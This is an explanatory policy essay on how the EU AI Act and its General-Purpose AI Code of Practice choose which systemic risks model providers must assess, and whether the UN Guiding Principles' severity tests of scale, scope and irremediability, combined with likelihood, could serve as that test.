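# Using human rights severity tests to decide which AI model risks must be assessed

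## Who must assess the risks of an AI model, and who chooses the risks

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess the large-scale risks those models create. Much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack, even if it is confident that the model could not. But the company decides for itself whether discrimination, or sexual images made of people without their consent, counts as a "systemic" risk of its model and so needs a full assessment.

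The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the Guiding Principles), an older standard for business, instead direct companies to consider how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. These tests include no list of specific hazards. In principle, a regulator could use them to decide which risks an AI developer must assess.

The Code limits companies' freedom to choose which risks to assess. Its text, reproduced in full in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, requires a signatory to draw on a set of examples when it lists possible risks, and these include non-discrimination and non-consensual intimate images. The company must therefore consider both. If it then concludes that they are not systemic risks of its model, the rest of the process no longer applies to them.

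Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also prohibited one of the two, AI-generated sexual content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says that nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes such images of an identifiable person without that person's freely given consent. The ban applies to finished systems and does not add the risk to the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess in the underlying model.

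### One model, many products

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's guide, gives ChatGPT as the best-known example, although ChatGPT is a product (an "AI system", in the Act's terms) and the model is the trained program underneath it. The company that develops the model and places it on the market is its provider. Other companies, which the Act calls downstream providers, build the model into their own products. They send text to it over the internet and receive its answers, or download it if the provider has published it, and they add their own instructions and data. Because connecting to a leading model costs far less than training one, a single model can end up inside thousands of products.

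A fault in an AI model can carry over into the products built on it. If a model tends to give lower marks to job applicants with foreign-sounding names, every recruitment tool that relies on it may do the same, and the makers of those tools may not know. The model's provider is well placed to study the problem once, at the source. But the provider does not know who is applying for which job, as the tool makers do, so there is a reasonable case for leaving some of the assessment to companies further down the supply chain.

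The AI Act partly takes that route. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting CVs among the "high-risk" uses, which carry their own rules. Those rules do not apply yet. EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Until then, whether anyone assesses hiring bias under the Act depends largely on what model providers choose to do.

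### What it takes to assess a risk

A full assessment under the Code has four steps, and the biological case shows how much work they involve.

1. **Identify.** The provider works out which systemic risks its model poses and writes scenarios for each, for instance one in which a person with little training uses the model to obtain a pathogen.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers background information from literature, incident records and interviews, and it tests the model. The tests may include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and without it. The provider then traces the paths from model to harm and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be numerical, or as rough as "unlikely" set against "high impact".
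3. **Judge.** It compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it has already set down in its safety framework, and it leaves a margin for error.
4. **Mitigate.** If the risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards, such as filters on what the model produces or limits on who may use it, and goes back to the first step.

The provider must complete this process before it places the model on the EU market, and repeat it when later events, such as a serious incident, undermine its conclusions. It reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It may not release the model until it has found the risks acceptable.

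Providers have a large choice at two of the four steps. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide at the third step how much risk is acceptable, though they must set the level in advance. A signatory must assess the risk from biological weapons, for example, but it decides what level of that risk is acceptable. The choice at the first step, about which risks enter the process, attracts less notice but may matter more, because a risk excluded there gets no dedicated testing and is never compared with an acceptable level.

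### The legal duty and the voluntary Code

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and intrusion.

The law identifies these models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. It presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the 10^23 that CSET gives as the cutoff for a general-purpose model. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the group. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement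 that Zacherl reproduces alongside the Code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold or create a quick way to contest the presumption.

The threshold determines who must assess risks but doesn't specify which ones. Article 55 adds little detail, referring only to "possible systemic risks". CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out its requirements. The Code partly fills the gap by requiring every signatory of the safety chapter to assess four specified systemic risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyber-attacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

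Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers may comply with the Act by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to CSET, the main benefit of signing is a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. However, the Code's stated objectives, which also appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, and Meta announced that it would not sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55, including assessing systemic risks, if its models meet the definition, but only signatories commit to assessing the four risks that the Code names.

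The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

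On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" is a fair description of the duties on models, but not of the Act as a whole, because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

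Legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the main changes as the delay for high-risk systems, the new ban on intimate images and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. None of these alters what Article 55 requires of model providers. So by December 2026 the duties were much the same, but the consequences of neglecting them had become more serious. The AI Office can also ask a provider why it left out a risk.

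### The Guiding Principles

The other approach predates large language models and grew out of disputes over mines, factories and supply chains. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, as Special Representative on human rights and business. An earlier UN draft, which would have placed human rights duties directly on companies, had just failed to win governments' support. Ruggie spent six years on research and consultation and attached the Guiding Principles to his final report. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011. *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, an online edition from Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Principles, notes that the vote was unanimous.

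The principles fall into three parts:

- **The state duty to protect.** Governments must protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies, through laws, enforcement and courts.
- **The corporate responsibility to respect.** Companies of every size and sector should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm in which they are involved.
- **Access to remedy.** People whose rights a company has harmed need an effective way to obtain redress.

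The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) deliberately use "must" for states, because treaties and other international law already bind them, and "should" for companies. They also expressly state that nothing in them creates new obligations under international law. For companies, they set a standard of expected conduct that applies in addition to national law, but courts do not enforce that standard in its own right. A government can give parts of it legal force, and the text encourages states to consider a mix of mandatory and voluntary measures. A binding duty on AI providers would be compatible with the Guiding Principles, but a legislature would have to create it.

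A company's responsibility to respect human rights covers its own acts and any harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if the company did not contribute to that harm. This matters for model providers because much of what their models do happens inside other companies' products.

To meet this responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four basic steps. The example below applies these steps to a provider about to release an image-generating model. It is only an illustration, because the Guiding Principles do not discuss AI.

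The provider would start by assessing whom the model could harm, and how. It would consider all internationally recognised human rights and consult the people who might be affected, or independent experts if it could not reach them. It would then act on the findings by giving someone responsibility and a budget, blocking requests to undress people in photographs, and using its influence over the companies that build on the model. Next, it would track whether these measures worked, for example by following complaints from people who found fake images of themselves. Finally, it would communicate what it had done, with formal reporting if the risks were severe. If the provider had caused or contributed to harm, it should also help to remedy it.

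Human rights due diligence under the Guiding Principles is broadly similar to the process in the Code. Both begin before launch, are repeated as circumstances change, and address harm to people outside the company. They differ in where they start. A signatory of the Code takes the four named risks as given and screens all others to determine which are systemic. Under the Guiding Principles, a company starts with the whole range of human rights and may not rule any out in advance. If its value chain is too large to examine in full, it may then concentrate on the areas where the risk to people is most significant.

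### Required and discretionary assessment

An assessment is *required* if the provider must carry it out whatever its own view of the risk, and *discretionary* if it depends on the provider's judgement. For a signatory of the Code, the assessment of biological weapons risk is required and the full assessment of discrimination is discretionary. The Code still calls on providers to interpret its risk categories in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, and a provider that judged discrimination to be a systemic risk of its model would have to complete all four steps. But whether the full assessment happens depends on that judgement, and the company making it would also have to pay for the extra work.

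The choice of which risks providers must assess was already disputed while the Code was in draft. CDT, a digital rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft's list of selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, even though the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights. The practical arguments for a short list of named hazards are that every provider knows what to do, the regulator can easily check compliance, and scarce testing expertise stays focused on a few dangers that could be catastrophic. Another argument is that leaving the remaining risks to providers makes use of what they know about their own models.

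Regulators have three options for deciding which categories of risk providers must assess and which are discretionary. They can name hazards, as the Code does, and add to the list when events show that something is missing. They can trust the provider's judgement and inspect it afterwards. Or they can write a general test and require an assessment of any risk that meets it. The severity tests of the Guiding Principles could serve as that test, though no law or code appears to use them this way for AI models so far. Someone would still have to apply the test, and if the provider does, it keeps much of its discretion.

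## Scale, scope and irremediability

A regulator applying the severity tests to AI models would have little official text to work with. The Guiding Principles refer to severity in several places but define it in a single sentence, in the official UN commentary on Principle 14: "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character." The UN human rights office later explained the three terms in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an interpretive guide it developed with John Ruggie. The guide has less authority than the commentary, but its definitions are more precise.

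Principle 14 is mainly about how much effort a company must make. A small firm can usually meet its responsibility with simpler procedures than a large one, unless the potential harms are severe. The guide gives the example of a company with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict zone. Its procedures must match the danger to people there. By the same reasoning, an AI start-up with a dozen engineers could not use its size to justify simpler procedures if millions of people relied on its model for medical advice.

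### What each test measures

*Scale* means the gravity of the harm to a person's right. The word is easy to misread because in everyday English a large-scale harm is one that reaches many people. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) points out that Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave use "scale" in this everyday sense, for the number of people affected, and "magnitude" for the depth of the intrusion, such as reading one private letter compared with reading five years of someone's diaries. The Guiding Principles use "scale" for that depth, so the torture of one prisoner has a very high scale even though its scope is one person.

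"Gravity" does not explain much, though. Legal scholars Malgieri and Santos complain that impact assessments rely on words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are only synonyms for severity. The criticism also applies to the UN guide, which gives examples of grave harm but no method for grading it. In Malgieri and Santos's own example, staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming the person there is worse, filming them at home through an open window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is among the worst intrusions. Most people would agree on that order but might not agree on where "severe" begins, which makes a grading method hard to write.

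*Phase 3* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights on assessing digital products, gives three rough grades for scale. The top grade covers harm that may cause death or badly damage someone's health or quality of life. The middle grade includes the loss of basic necessities such as education or a livelihood, and the lowest covers everything else.

*Scope* is the number of people the harm affects or could affect, including those who will feel it only later, as with slow pollution. It differs from market reach because a model with a hundred million users may harm only a few hundred of them. The model may also harm people who have never used it, such as a job applicant whom a recruitment tool rejects.

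A raw count of the people harmed may not show who they are, so Kernell and Veiberg also consider the share of a population or group that is affected. They give a harm their top grade for scope if it affects more than 20% of the population in the area or more than half of an identifiable group. In their example, a harm affects 0.1% of a platform's users but 25% of a religious minority, and they treat the 25% as more relevant. On a platform with a million users, that would mean 1,000 people out of a minority of 4,000.

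*Irremediability* refers to the limits on restoring people to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. It concerns the person's situation, so a harm can be remediable even if the event that caused it is physically irreversible. Nobody can make a leaked password secret again, but the account holder can choose a new one and, if no thief has used the old one, be as safe as before. A leaked HIV diagnosis is just as impossible to take back, and the person can't replace it as they could a password. A harm can also be irremediable when the event is reversible. A platform can restore a wrongly deleted post in seconds, but if the post was a call to vote and the election is over, its author has permanently lost the chance to encourage people to vote in it.

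Delay can also make a harm harder or even impossible to remedy. The UN guide describes workers whom a company dismisses unfairly. If the remedy is slow, they may have to move away to find other work, which makes reinstating them harder.

### One test is enough

Under the United Nations guide, a harm that meets only one of the three tests can reasonably be considered severe, although grave or widespread harms are often harder to remedy as well. The *Statement of Salient Issues* in the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, which helps companies report on human rights, joins the tests with "and/or".

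A harm can therefore qualify if it ruins one person's life, or if it is modest but affects a very large number of people. Neither the Guiding Principles nor the guide sets a minimum for any of the tests, and Kernell and Veiberg state that no universal threshold exists.

The Guiding Principles use severity mostly to rank harms. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its harms at once should begin with the most severe, or with those that would become irremediable if it delayed. The United Nations commentary adds that severity in this context is "not an absolute concept" but is relative to the other harms the company has identified. A leak of customers' addresses might rank first for a furniture retailer but twentieth for a maker of surveillance software. The test is therefore hard to use as a legal threshold, because even a company whose harms are all mild has a most severe one.

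In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a draft commentary with the same title as the UN guide, the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) stresses how limited the permission in Principle 24 is. He reads "necessary" strictly, so a company may rank its harms only when it has no real alternative. The company must still address the harm it ranks last, and according to the UN guide, a harm that looks minor at first can become serious if the company neglects it.

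Backer also notes a change from the 2010 draft, whose commentary singled out cases where "the risk of irremediable impact is high". The final commentary refers instead to how delay affects whether a harm can be remedied. This wording is broader because it includes harms that can be remedied now but not later.

Principle 24 sets the order in which companies *respond* to harms, and a company can rank only the harms it has already found. A rule that used severity to decide which AI model risks a provider must assess would therefore require a rough look at every risk first. Under the commentary, companies should follow this order "in the absence of specific legal guidance", so states remain free to set the priorities themselves, as Backer observes. CADE's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation* summarises a guide that encourages policymakers to prioritise technology risks by their scale, scope and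 remediability.

### Severity to whom?

Companies already rank risks, usually by what they could cost the business. In corporate reporting, "materiality" is the threshold for what a company discloses. Shift's *What are salient human rights issues?* explains that materiality depends on the chosen audience or goal, such as shareholders or profit. Regardless of audience, a company's *salient* human rights issues are the rights at risk of the most severe harm through its activities and business relationships, with likelihood as a secondary consideration.

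Ranking risks by harm to the company and ranking them by harm to people can give opposite answers. Suppose an AI provider has a contract dispute with a data-centre supplier, and its translation model has also mistranslated the statements of thirty asylum seekers. The dispute could greatly reduce the year's profits, but it doesn't obviously harm anyone's rights. The mistranslations might cost the company nothing, because asylum seekers rarely have the money to sue, but they could lead to the asylum seekers being deported to a country where they are in danger.

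Shift argues that the greatest risks to people tend to converge strongly with risks to the business. This is plausible for a large consumer brand, which can face lawsuits and bad publicity, but less plausible when the victims are poor or do not know that an AI system was involved. The Guiding Principles allow a company to handle human rights within its ordinary risk management, provided that it looks beyond risks to itself.

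### Why the people affected have a say

Outsiders often cannot tell how grave a harm is. Publishing a home address may be a nuisance for one person but a mortal danger for another who is hiding from a violent former partner. Similarly, Kernell and Veiberg argue that a biased credit refusal is more severe for a poor applicant than for a wealthy one, who may also have the means to appeal. They therefore count vulnerability as part of scale.

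This is one reason why Principle 18 calls for consultation with people who might be affected. According to the United Nations commentary, the aim of an assessment is to understand "the specific impacts on specific people". A company that skips consultation may also misjudge irremediability. Backer cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' 2012 judgment on the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in Ecuador. He reports Salvador Herencia-Carrasco's reading that a failure to consult led to priorities that ignored how irremediable the community considered the harm.

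Malgieri and Santos report that the European Court of Human Rights considers both what is objectively at stake and how the applicant perceives it.

It is sensible to treat affected people as the best source on what a harm would do to their lives, but as a less reliable source on whether it is happening. Kernell and Veiberg describe users who believe that a platform is hiding their posts when the posts are simply unpopular. They also describe people who feel safe because a service claims to anonymise their data, although the method is flawed and others could identify them.

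Consultation is harder for the provider of a general-purpose model than for a mining company, which can visit the village next to its mine. The people a model might harm are scattered across many countries and products, and many do not know they are at risk. Model providers may well end up using independent experts as their normal method rather than as a fallback.

### Five hard cases

The readings in this table apply the three definitions to AI by analogy.

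| Harm | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Highest | One person, or every user at similar risk | Total |
| A small privacy loss for 100 million users | Low for most of them | Very large | Low until someone shares the data |
| A sexual image made without consent that people keep copying | High | One person, or everyone the tool could target | High, and worse with delay |
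| Personal data memorised in a model's weights | Anything from trivial to life-threatening | Unknown | Depends on who holds copies of the model |
| A wrongful refusal of benefits, later reversed with back pay | Medium to high | One claimant, or everyone the system misjudged | Low for the money, sometimes high for what followed |

Few people would dispute the scale or irremediability of the death. The United Nations guide gives harm to life as an example where severity may be self-evident, and a scope of one does not reduce that severity. Judges could disagree about the scope, because the past event had one victim, but an assessment of the model's risk should count every user who might confide suicidal thoughts to it and get a similar reply. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework allows for both views, since a company can report a severe harm without treating it as a salient issue if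 it was isolated and unlikely to recur.

Causation would also be in dispute, because the person may have been ill for years before opening the chatbot. That affects what the provider owes the family, but it does not make the death less severe. Malgieri and Santos treat intention similarly, as relevant to the punishment a court sets but not to the severity of the interference.

Suppose a provider keeps users' conversations for a month longer than it promised. The harm to most users is slight, and the provider can largely remedy it by deleting the files if nobody has copied them. Only scope, the number of people affected, suggests that the harm is severe. Under Kernell and Veiberg's percentages, the grade for scope depends on the area chosen. A hundred million people are about 22% of the EU's population, which is enough for the top grade, but little more than 1% of the world's.

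One judge might say that a trivial harm remains trivial however often it occurs. Another might say that meeting one test is enough, and that a hundred million broken promises amount to a serious loss of privacy. EU case law gives the second view a little support. Malgieri and Santos note that the EU's Court of Justice recognises no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that even fear of misuse can count as damage. But those rulings concern who may claim compensation, and they establish only that a small harm is a harm, not that it is severe.

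A better argument is that the hundred million users face different risks. They probably include journalists with sources to protect and people asking about abortion where it is a crime. An extra month of storage could endanger them, and an average across all users would hide that danger.

When an AI tool is used to make a sexual image of someone, the scope of the harm is one person, however many people see the image, because the viewers are not the victims. More views do increase the scale of the harm, because each new audience adds to the humiliation and to the chance that an employer or relative will come across the image. The scope grows only if the assessment covers everyone whom the same tool could be used to depict this way.

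On irremediability, some judges might accept that quick removal, together with software that blocks known copies, brings the victim close to her earlier position. Others would say that she can never again be sure the picture is gone. Both groups would have reason to act fast, since an image on one website may spread to hundreds within days, and Principle 24 warns about this kind of delay. Some would skip the three tests altogether. In advice on conflict-affected areas, the UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights has described sexual and gender-based harassment as severe in itself, although Backer considers that conclusion open to debate.

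A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retain a passage of the training data so closely that the model can repeat it. The scale of the harm depends on the passage, and could be great for a psychiatric record or the address of a women's refuge but is minimal for a company's public phone number. Nobody has a full list of what a large model has memorised, so any estimate of the scope is a guess.

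The main dispute is over when the harm begins. Under the United Nations guide, an impact occurs when an action reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. One reading is that the harm is only potential until the model reveals the data. Another is that holding the data without permission already interferes with the right to data protection. Malgieri and Santos lean towards this broader reading because they do not think an interference has to cause tangible damage.

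The case also shows why irremediability differs from technical difficulty. Removing one passage from the weights may be very hard. But if the provider runs the model on its own servers and a filter reliably stops it from repeating the passage, the person could be almost as safe as before. If the provider has published the weights, anyone with a copy can switch the filter off, and the provider cannot recall the copies. Kernell and Veiberg reach a similar view about data that a company has shared with others, since no single company can retrieve it.

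A refusal of benefits may not be fully remediable, even though the loss was money and back pay with interest restores the sum. In the months before she is repaid, the claimant may have borrowed from a loan shark, gone without medicine or lost her flat. Kernell and Veiberg reason in the same way that when a sentencing algorithm leads to excessive prison terms, a court can correct the sentence but cannot give back the years of family life.

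Two careful judges could read the same file and disagree about irremediability because one describes the harm as a late payment and the other as a winter without income. The second description fits the definition better, since irremediability depends on the person's situation and not on the debt. It also takes more work, because somebody has to find out what happened to the person.

### Does ranking harms put some rights above others?

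Human rights lawyers generally hold that rights are indivisible, meaning that they depend on each other and none outranks the rest. Backer quotes a statement of this view that concludes "a prioritization is not possible". If that is right, a test that prioritizes some harms seems wrong in principle.

The usual reply is that Principle 24 ranks harms, not rights, and harms to the same right can range from trivial to terrible. A provider whose model helps a government find and jail a dissident has gravely damaged free expression, while one whose fitness app recommends a slightly unhealthy breakfast has barely affected the right to health. Putting the dissident first doesn't imply that free expression matters more than health. Backer adds that putting harms in sequence is an alternative to weighing rights against each other. Providers have to decide which problem to deal with first, but not whether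 one person's privacy is worth less than another's safety.

That reply works in theory, but in practice a hierarchy of rights tends to return. The UN guide cites harms to life and health as examples of self-evidently severe harm. Kernell and Veiberg's top grade for scale mostly concerns death and health, so censorship that injured nobody could get the middle or lowest grade, however thorough it was. The European Court of Human Rights has likewise called the right to life and the ban on torture the "most fundamental provisions" of the European Convention. Assessors can limit the problem by asking how much of a right someone has lost, as well as whether the loss made them ill.

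There is also the practical objection that putting off lower-ranked harms is acceptable only if the company eventually gets to them. A mining company may work its way down the list over the twenty-year life of a mine. An AI provider that releases a new model every few months, and draws up a new list each time, might never get past the top. For people whose harms always rank last, this would be hard to tell apart from waiving the provider's duty to deal with those harms.

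### Can money remedy a grave harm?

The official texts appear to conflict on compensation. The United Nations commentary on Principle 25 lists it as a form of remedy, along with apologies, restitution, rehabilitation and punishment. But under the interpretive guide, compensation makes a harm less irremediable only to the extent that it restores people to an equivalent position, which no payment does for someone who has died or for a survivor of torture.

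One passage covers what victims are owed after a harm, and the other covers how severe the harm is. Compensation belongs in the first even when it restores very little, because a bereaved family still has rent to pay and is entitled to have the wrong acknowledged. The guide is right to exclude a company's willingness to pay from the assessment of severity. If it counted, a rich company could make its harms look less severe by setting aside a larger fund, and the gravest risks from the wealthiest AI providers would rank lower.

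Money fully remedies some harms, such as unpaid wages or a wrongful bank charge, if it arrives before the loss leads to further losses. For other harms, it is only a partial remedy. Kernell and Veiberg suggest considering, among other things, whether the affected group accepts the remedy. Acceptance is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the remedy is adequate. A family in debt may accept a settlement within a week because it cannot afford to refuse, even if the money does not repair the harm.

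## Likelihood and the ranking of risks

The severity tests describe how bad a harm would be if it happened. Many of the harms assessed for a new AI model have not happened yet, so the provider also has to consider likelihood, the chance that each one occurs. It then has to combine severity and likelihood into a single ranking, and its choice of method can move a risk from first place to last.

### Severity first, or severity times probability

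Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles ranks harms by severity and does not mention likelihood. Specialists who apply it usually consider likelihood second. *Prioritisation Under the CSDDD*, an article from the public-interest lawyers' group Frank Bold, treats severity as the main factor for human rights harms and uses likelihood to order harms of comparable severity. In its example, taken from 2018 OECD guidance, a natural disaster at a power plant may be unlikely but could kill many people, so the company may have to deal with it before milder, more frequent harms.

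Engineers and insurers more often calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the glossary in the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The two can be combined in other ways, so the Act does not strictly require multiplication, but many risk managers would read it as if it did.

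Suppose an AI system that controls a chemical plant has two faults. The rare fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 20,000 people, while the regular fault kills three people every year. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives an expected two deaths a year for the rare fault and three for the regular one, so the regular fault ranks higher. If risks are ranked by severity first, the rare fault ranks higher because it could kill 20,000 people at once.

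If the operator can repair only one fault, multiplying likelihood by severity to choose it saves more lives on average. But averages are a better guide for an insurer with thousands of separate policies than for a town facing one irreversible disaster. The probability of a rare event is also hard to estimate, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to underestimate it.

Applied strictly, though, the severity-first method gives absurd results. It would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of 10,000 deaths above the near-certain deaths of 9,000 people. Frank Bold's condition of "comparable severity" avoids this if the severity bands are broad enough to include both disasters in the same band, so that likelihood decides between them. But broader bands let likelihood determine more of the ranking, and if they are very broad, severity hardly affects it.

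### Three risks, five rankings

In this invented example, a provider scores three risks of a new language model from 1 to 5 on how grave, widespread, hard to remedy and likely they are, with 5 the highest score.

| Risk | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fatal medical advice to people with a rare disease | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B: advertisers can infer users' shopping habits from their chats | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
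| C: a government identifies anonymous critics by their writing style | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The provider can combine these scores in several ways that all look reasonable.

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the three severity scores | 12 | 9 | 12 | A and C tie, then B |
| Add them, then multiply by likelihood | 12 | 45 | 36 | B, C, A |
| Add them, and use likelihood only to break ties | 12 | 9 | 12 | C, A, B |
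| Take the highest severity score | 5 | 5 | 5 | All tie |
| Multiply all four scores | 50 | 100 | 180 | C, B, A |

B ranks first if the provider multiplies summed severity by likelihood, because B is almost certain to happen. If the provider ranks by severity and uses likelihood only to break ties, C ranks first and B ranks last.

Taking the highest single score follows the rule that one test is enough to make a harm severe. All three risks score 5 on at least one test, so they tie. If the provider breaks the tie by likelihood, B moves to the top again. Ranking by "severity first" can therefore put B at either end of the list, depending on how the provider measures severity.

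The judgments about each risk are the same in every row, and only the ranking method changes. A provider that did not want to study how governments might use its model could try several methods and keep one that did not put C first. A regulator that wanted to compare rankings between companies would have to fix the method before anyone saw the scores.

### Why the arithmetic is doubtful

Scores like these are ordinal, meaning they record only order. A 4 is worse than a 3, and a 3 is worse than a 2, but the two steps may be very different in size. Adding the scores treats the steps as equal. Multiplying them also assumes that a 4 is twice as bad, or twice as likely, as a 2.

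These assumptions can change the ranking. Suppose the provider decides that each grade of severity is twice as bad as the one below it, and relabels the grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every harm keeps its place on every scale, but the sums become 34 for A, 20 for B and 28 for C. A and C no longer tie, and A replaces C at the top of the severity-first ranking.

Likelihood scores have the same weakness. If a 3 means a 70% chance and a 5 means 90%, C's summed severity of 12 becomes 8.4 and B's 9 becomes 8.1, so C ranks higher. If a 3 means a 10% chance and a 5 still means 90%, C drops to 1.2 and B ranks well above it.

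A five-grade scale also obscures very large differences. An AI model could harm anywhere from one person to billions, yet the top score for scope is only five times the bottom one. A likelihood score of 1 might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion, and risk A would score 12 either way.

Adding the severity scores also conflicts with the rule that meeting one test is enough to make a harm severe. A harm that scores 5 on one test and 1 on the other two totals 7, so it ranks below a harm that scores 3 on all three and totals 9, even though only the first harm reaches the top grade on any test. The sum may count one feature twice, since a death would almost automatically score 5 for both scale and irremediability.

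Ordinal scores justify ranking one risk above another if it scores at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one, because that order holds however the provider spaces the grades. No pair among A, B and C meets this condition. Each order in the table therefore depends on a judgement about how much weight to give wide reach relative to gravity, or likelihood relative to both. The provider would do better to state that judgement in a few sentences that others can dispute, and to use arithmetic only for real quantities such as a measured error rate.

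In a 2024 article on due diligence standards, João Teixeira de Freitas of the Brussels School of Governance distinguishes two stages at which companies may have to prioritise: when they choose what to evaluate and when they choose which harms to act on. A bad ranking probably does more damage at the first stage, because a provider can later reorder only the harms it has evaluated.

### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

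According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published its AI guidance on 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and applies the OECD's general due diligence process to companies that supply, develop or use AI. It describes the significance of a harm, or its "saliency", as a function of likelihood and severity, but does not specify the function. A company could therefore use almost any row of the table above.

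The guidance gives AI examples for each factor:

- **Scale:** a system that helps set the length of prison sentences, explicit images made to harass and blackmail someone, and the tracking of a target group's daily movements.
- **Scope:** data centres that draw too much water where local supplies are at risk, and biased recommendations that cancel welfare payments for thousands of families.
- **Irremediability:** a chatbot that recommends self-harm, or harm to others, to a user.
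- **Likelihood:** many reports of people misusing similar systems, and a chatbot whose users report violent content in 20% of cases.

The examples help newcomers understand each word, but they would not help much with scoring. The OECD does not grade them, and most could illustrate more than one factor. Thousands of families losing their income, for example, is both a grave and a widespread harm. The 20% figure measures how many users report violent content, not how many are harmed by it.

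The OECD advises a developer facing both rare, grave risks and common, lesser ones to show that it considers and monitors both, and that it has processes to respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. The provider in the invented example could start with A or with B if it could defend its choice. The OECD expects a credible process and encourages companies to consult the people affected and publish their criteria. These steps make the reasoning easier to check but leave the decision with the company.

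Two of the practical suggestions help more in deciding which risks need a full assessment. A company can set thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, and use them to trigger deeper work. If it cannot study every AI system in depth, it can screen each new one with a short questionnaire and escalate those that show signs of high risk. A regulator could require either, but under the guidance the company sets the thresholds and writes the questions itself.

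OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, was disappointed that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI". It wanted a list of risks with detailed examples, and more on repressive governments as users of AI. According to Petterson, the trade unions' advisory committee made a similar complaint and called the approach "risk-agnostic".

The complaint is partly fair. The guidance does have a box of high-risk uses, including weapons development, recruitment, asylum decisions, and mental health advice to minors. But the box doesn't describe what could go wrong in each use, and a small firm without human rights staff may not work that out for itself. Even a severity-based rule might therefore need a list to help companies find risks, without limiting which risks count. OECD Watch still values the guidance for its risk-based approach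 and its emphasis on consulting affected people.

### The Council of Europe's treaty and method

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI. Under Article 1(2), governments should scale their measures to the "severity and probability" of harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists the same two factors among the risk assessment requirements in Article 16.

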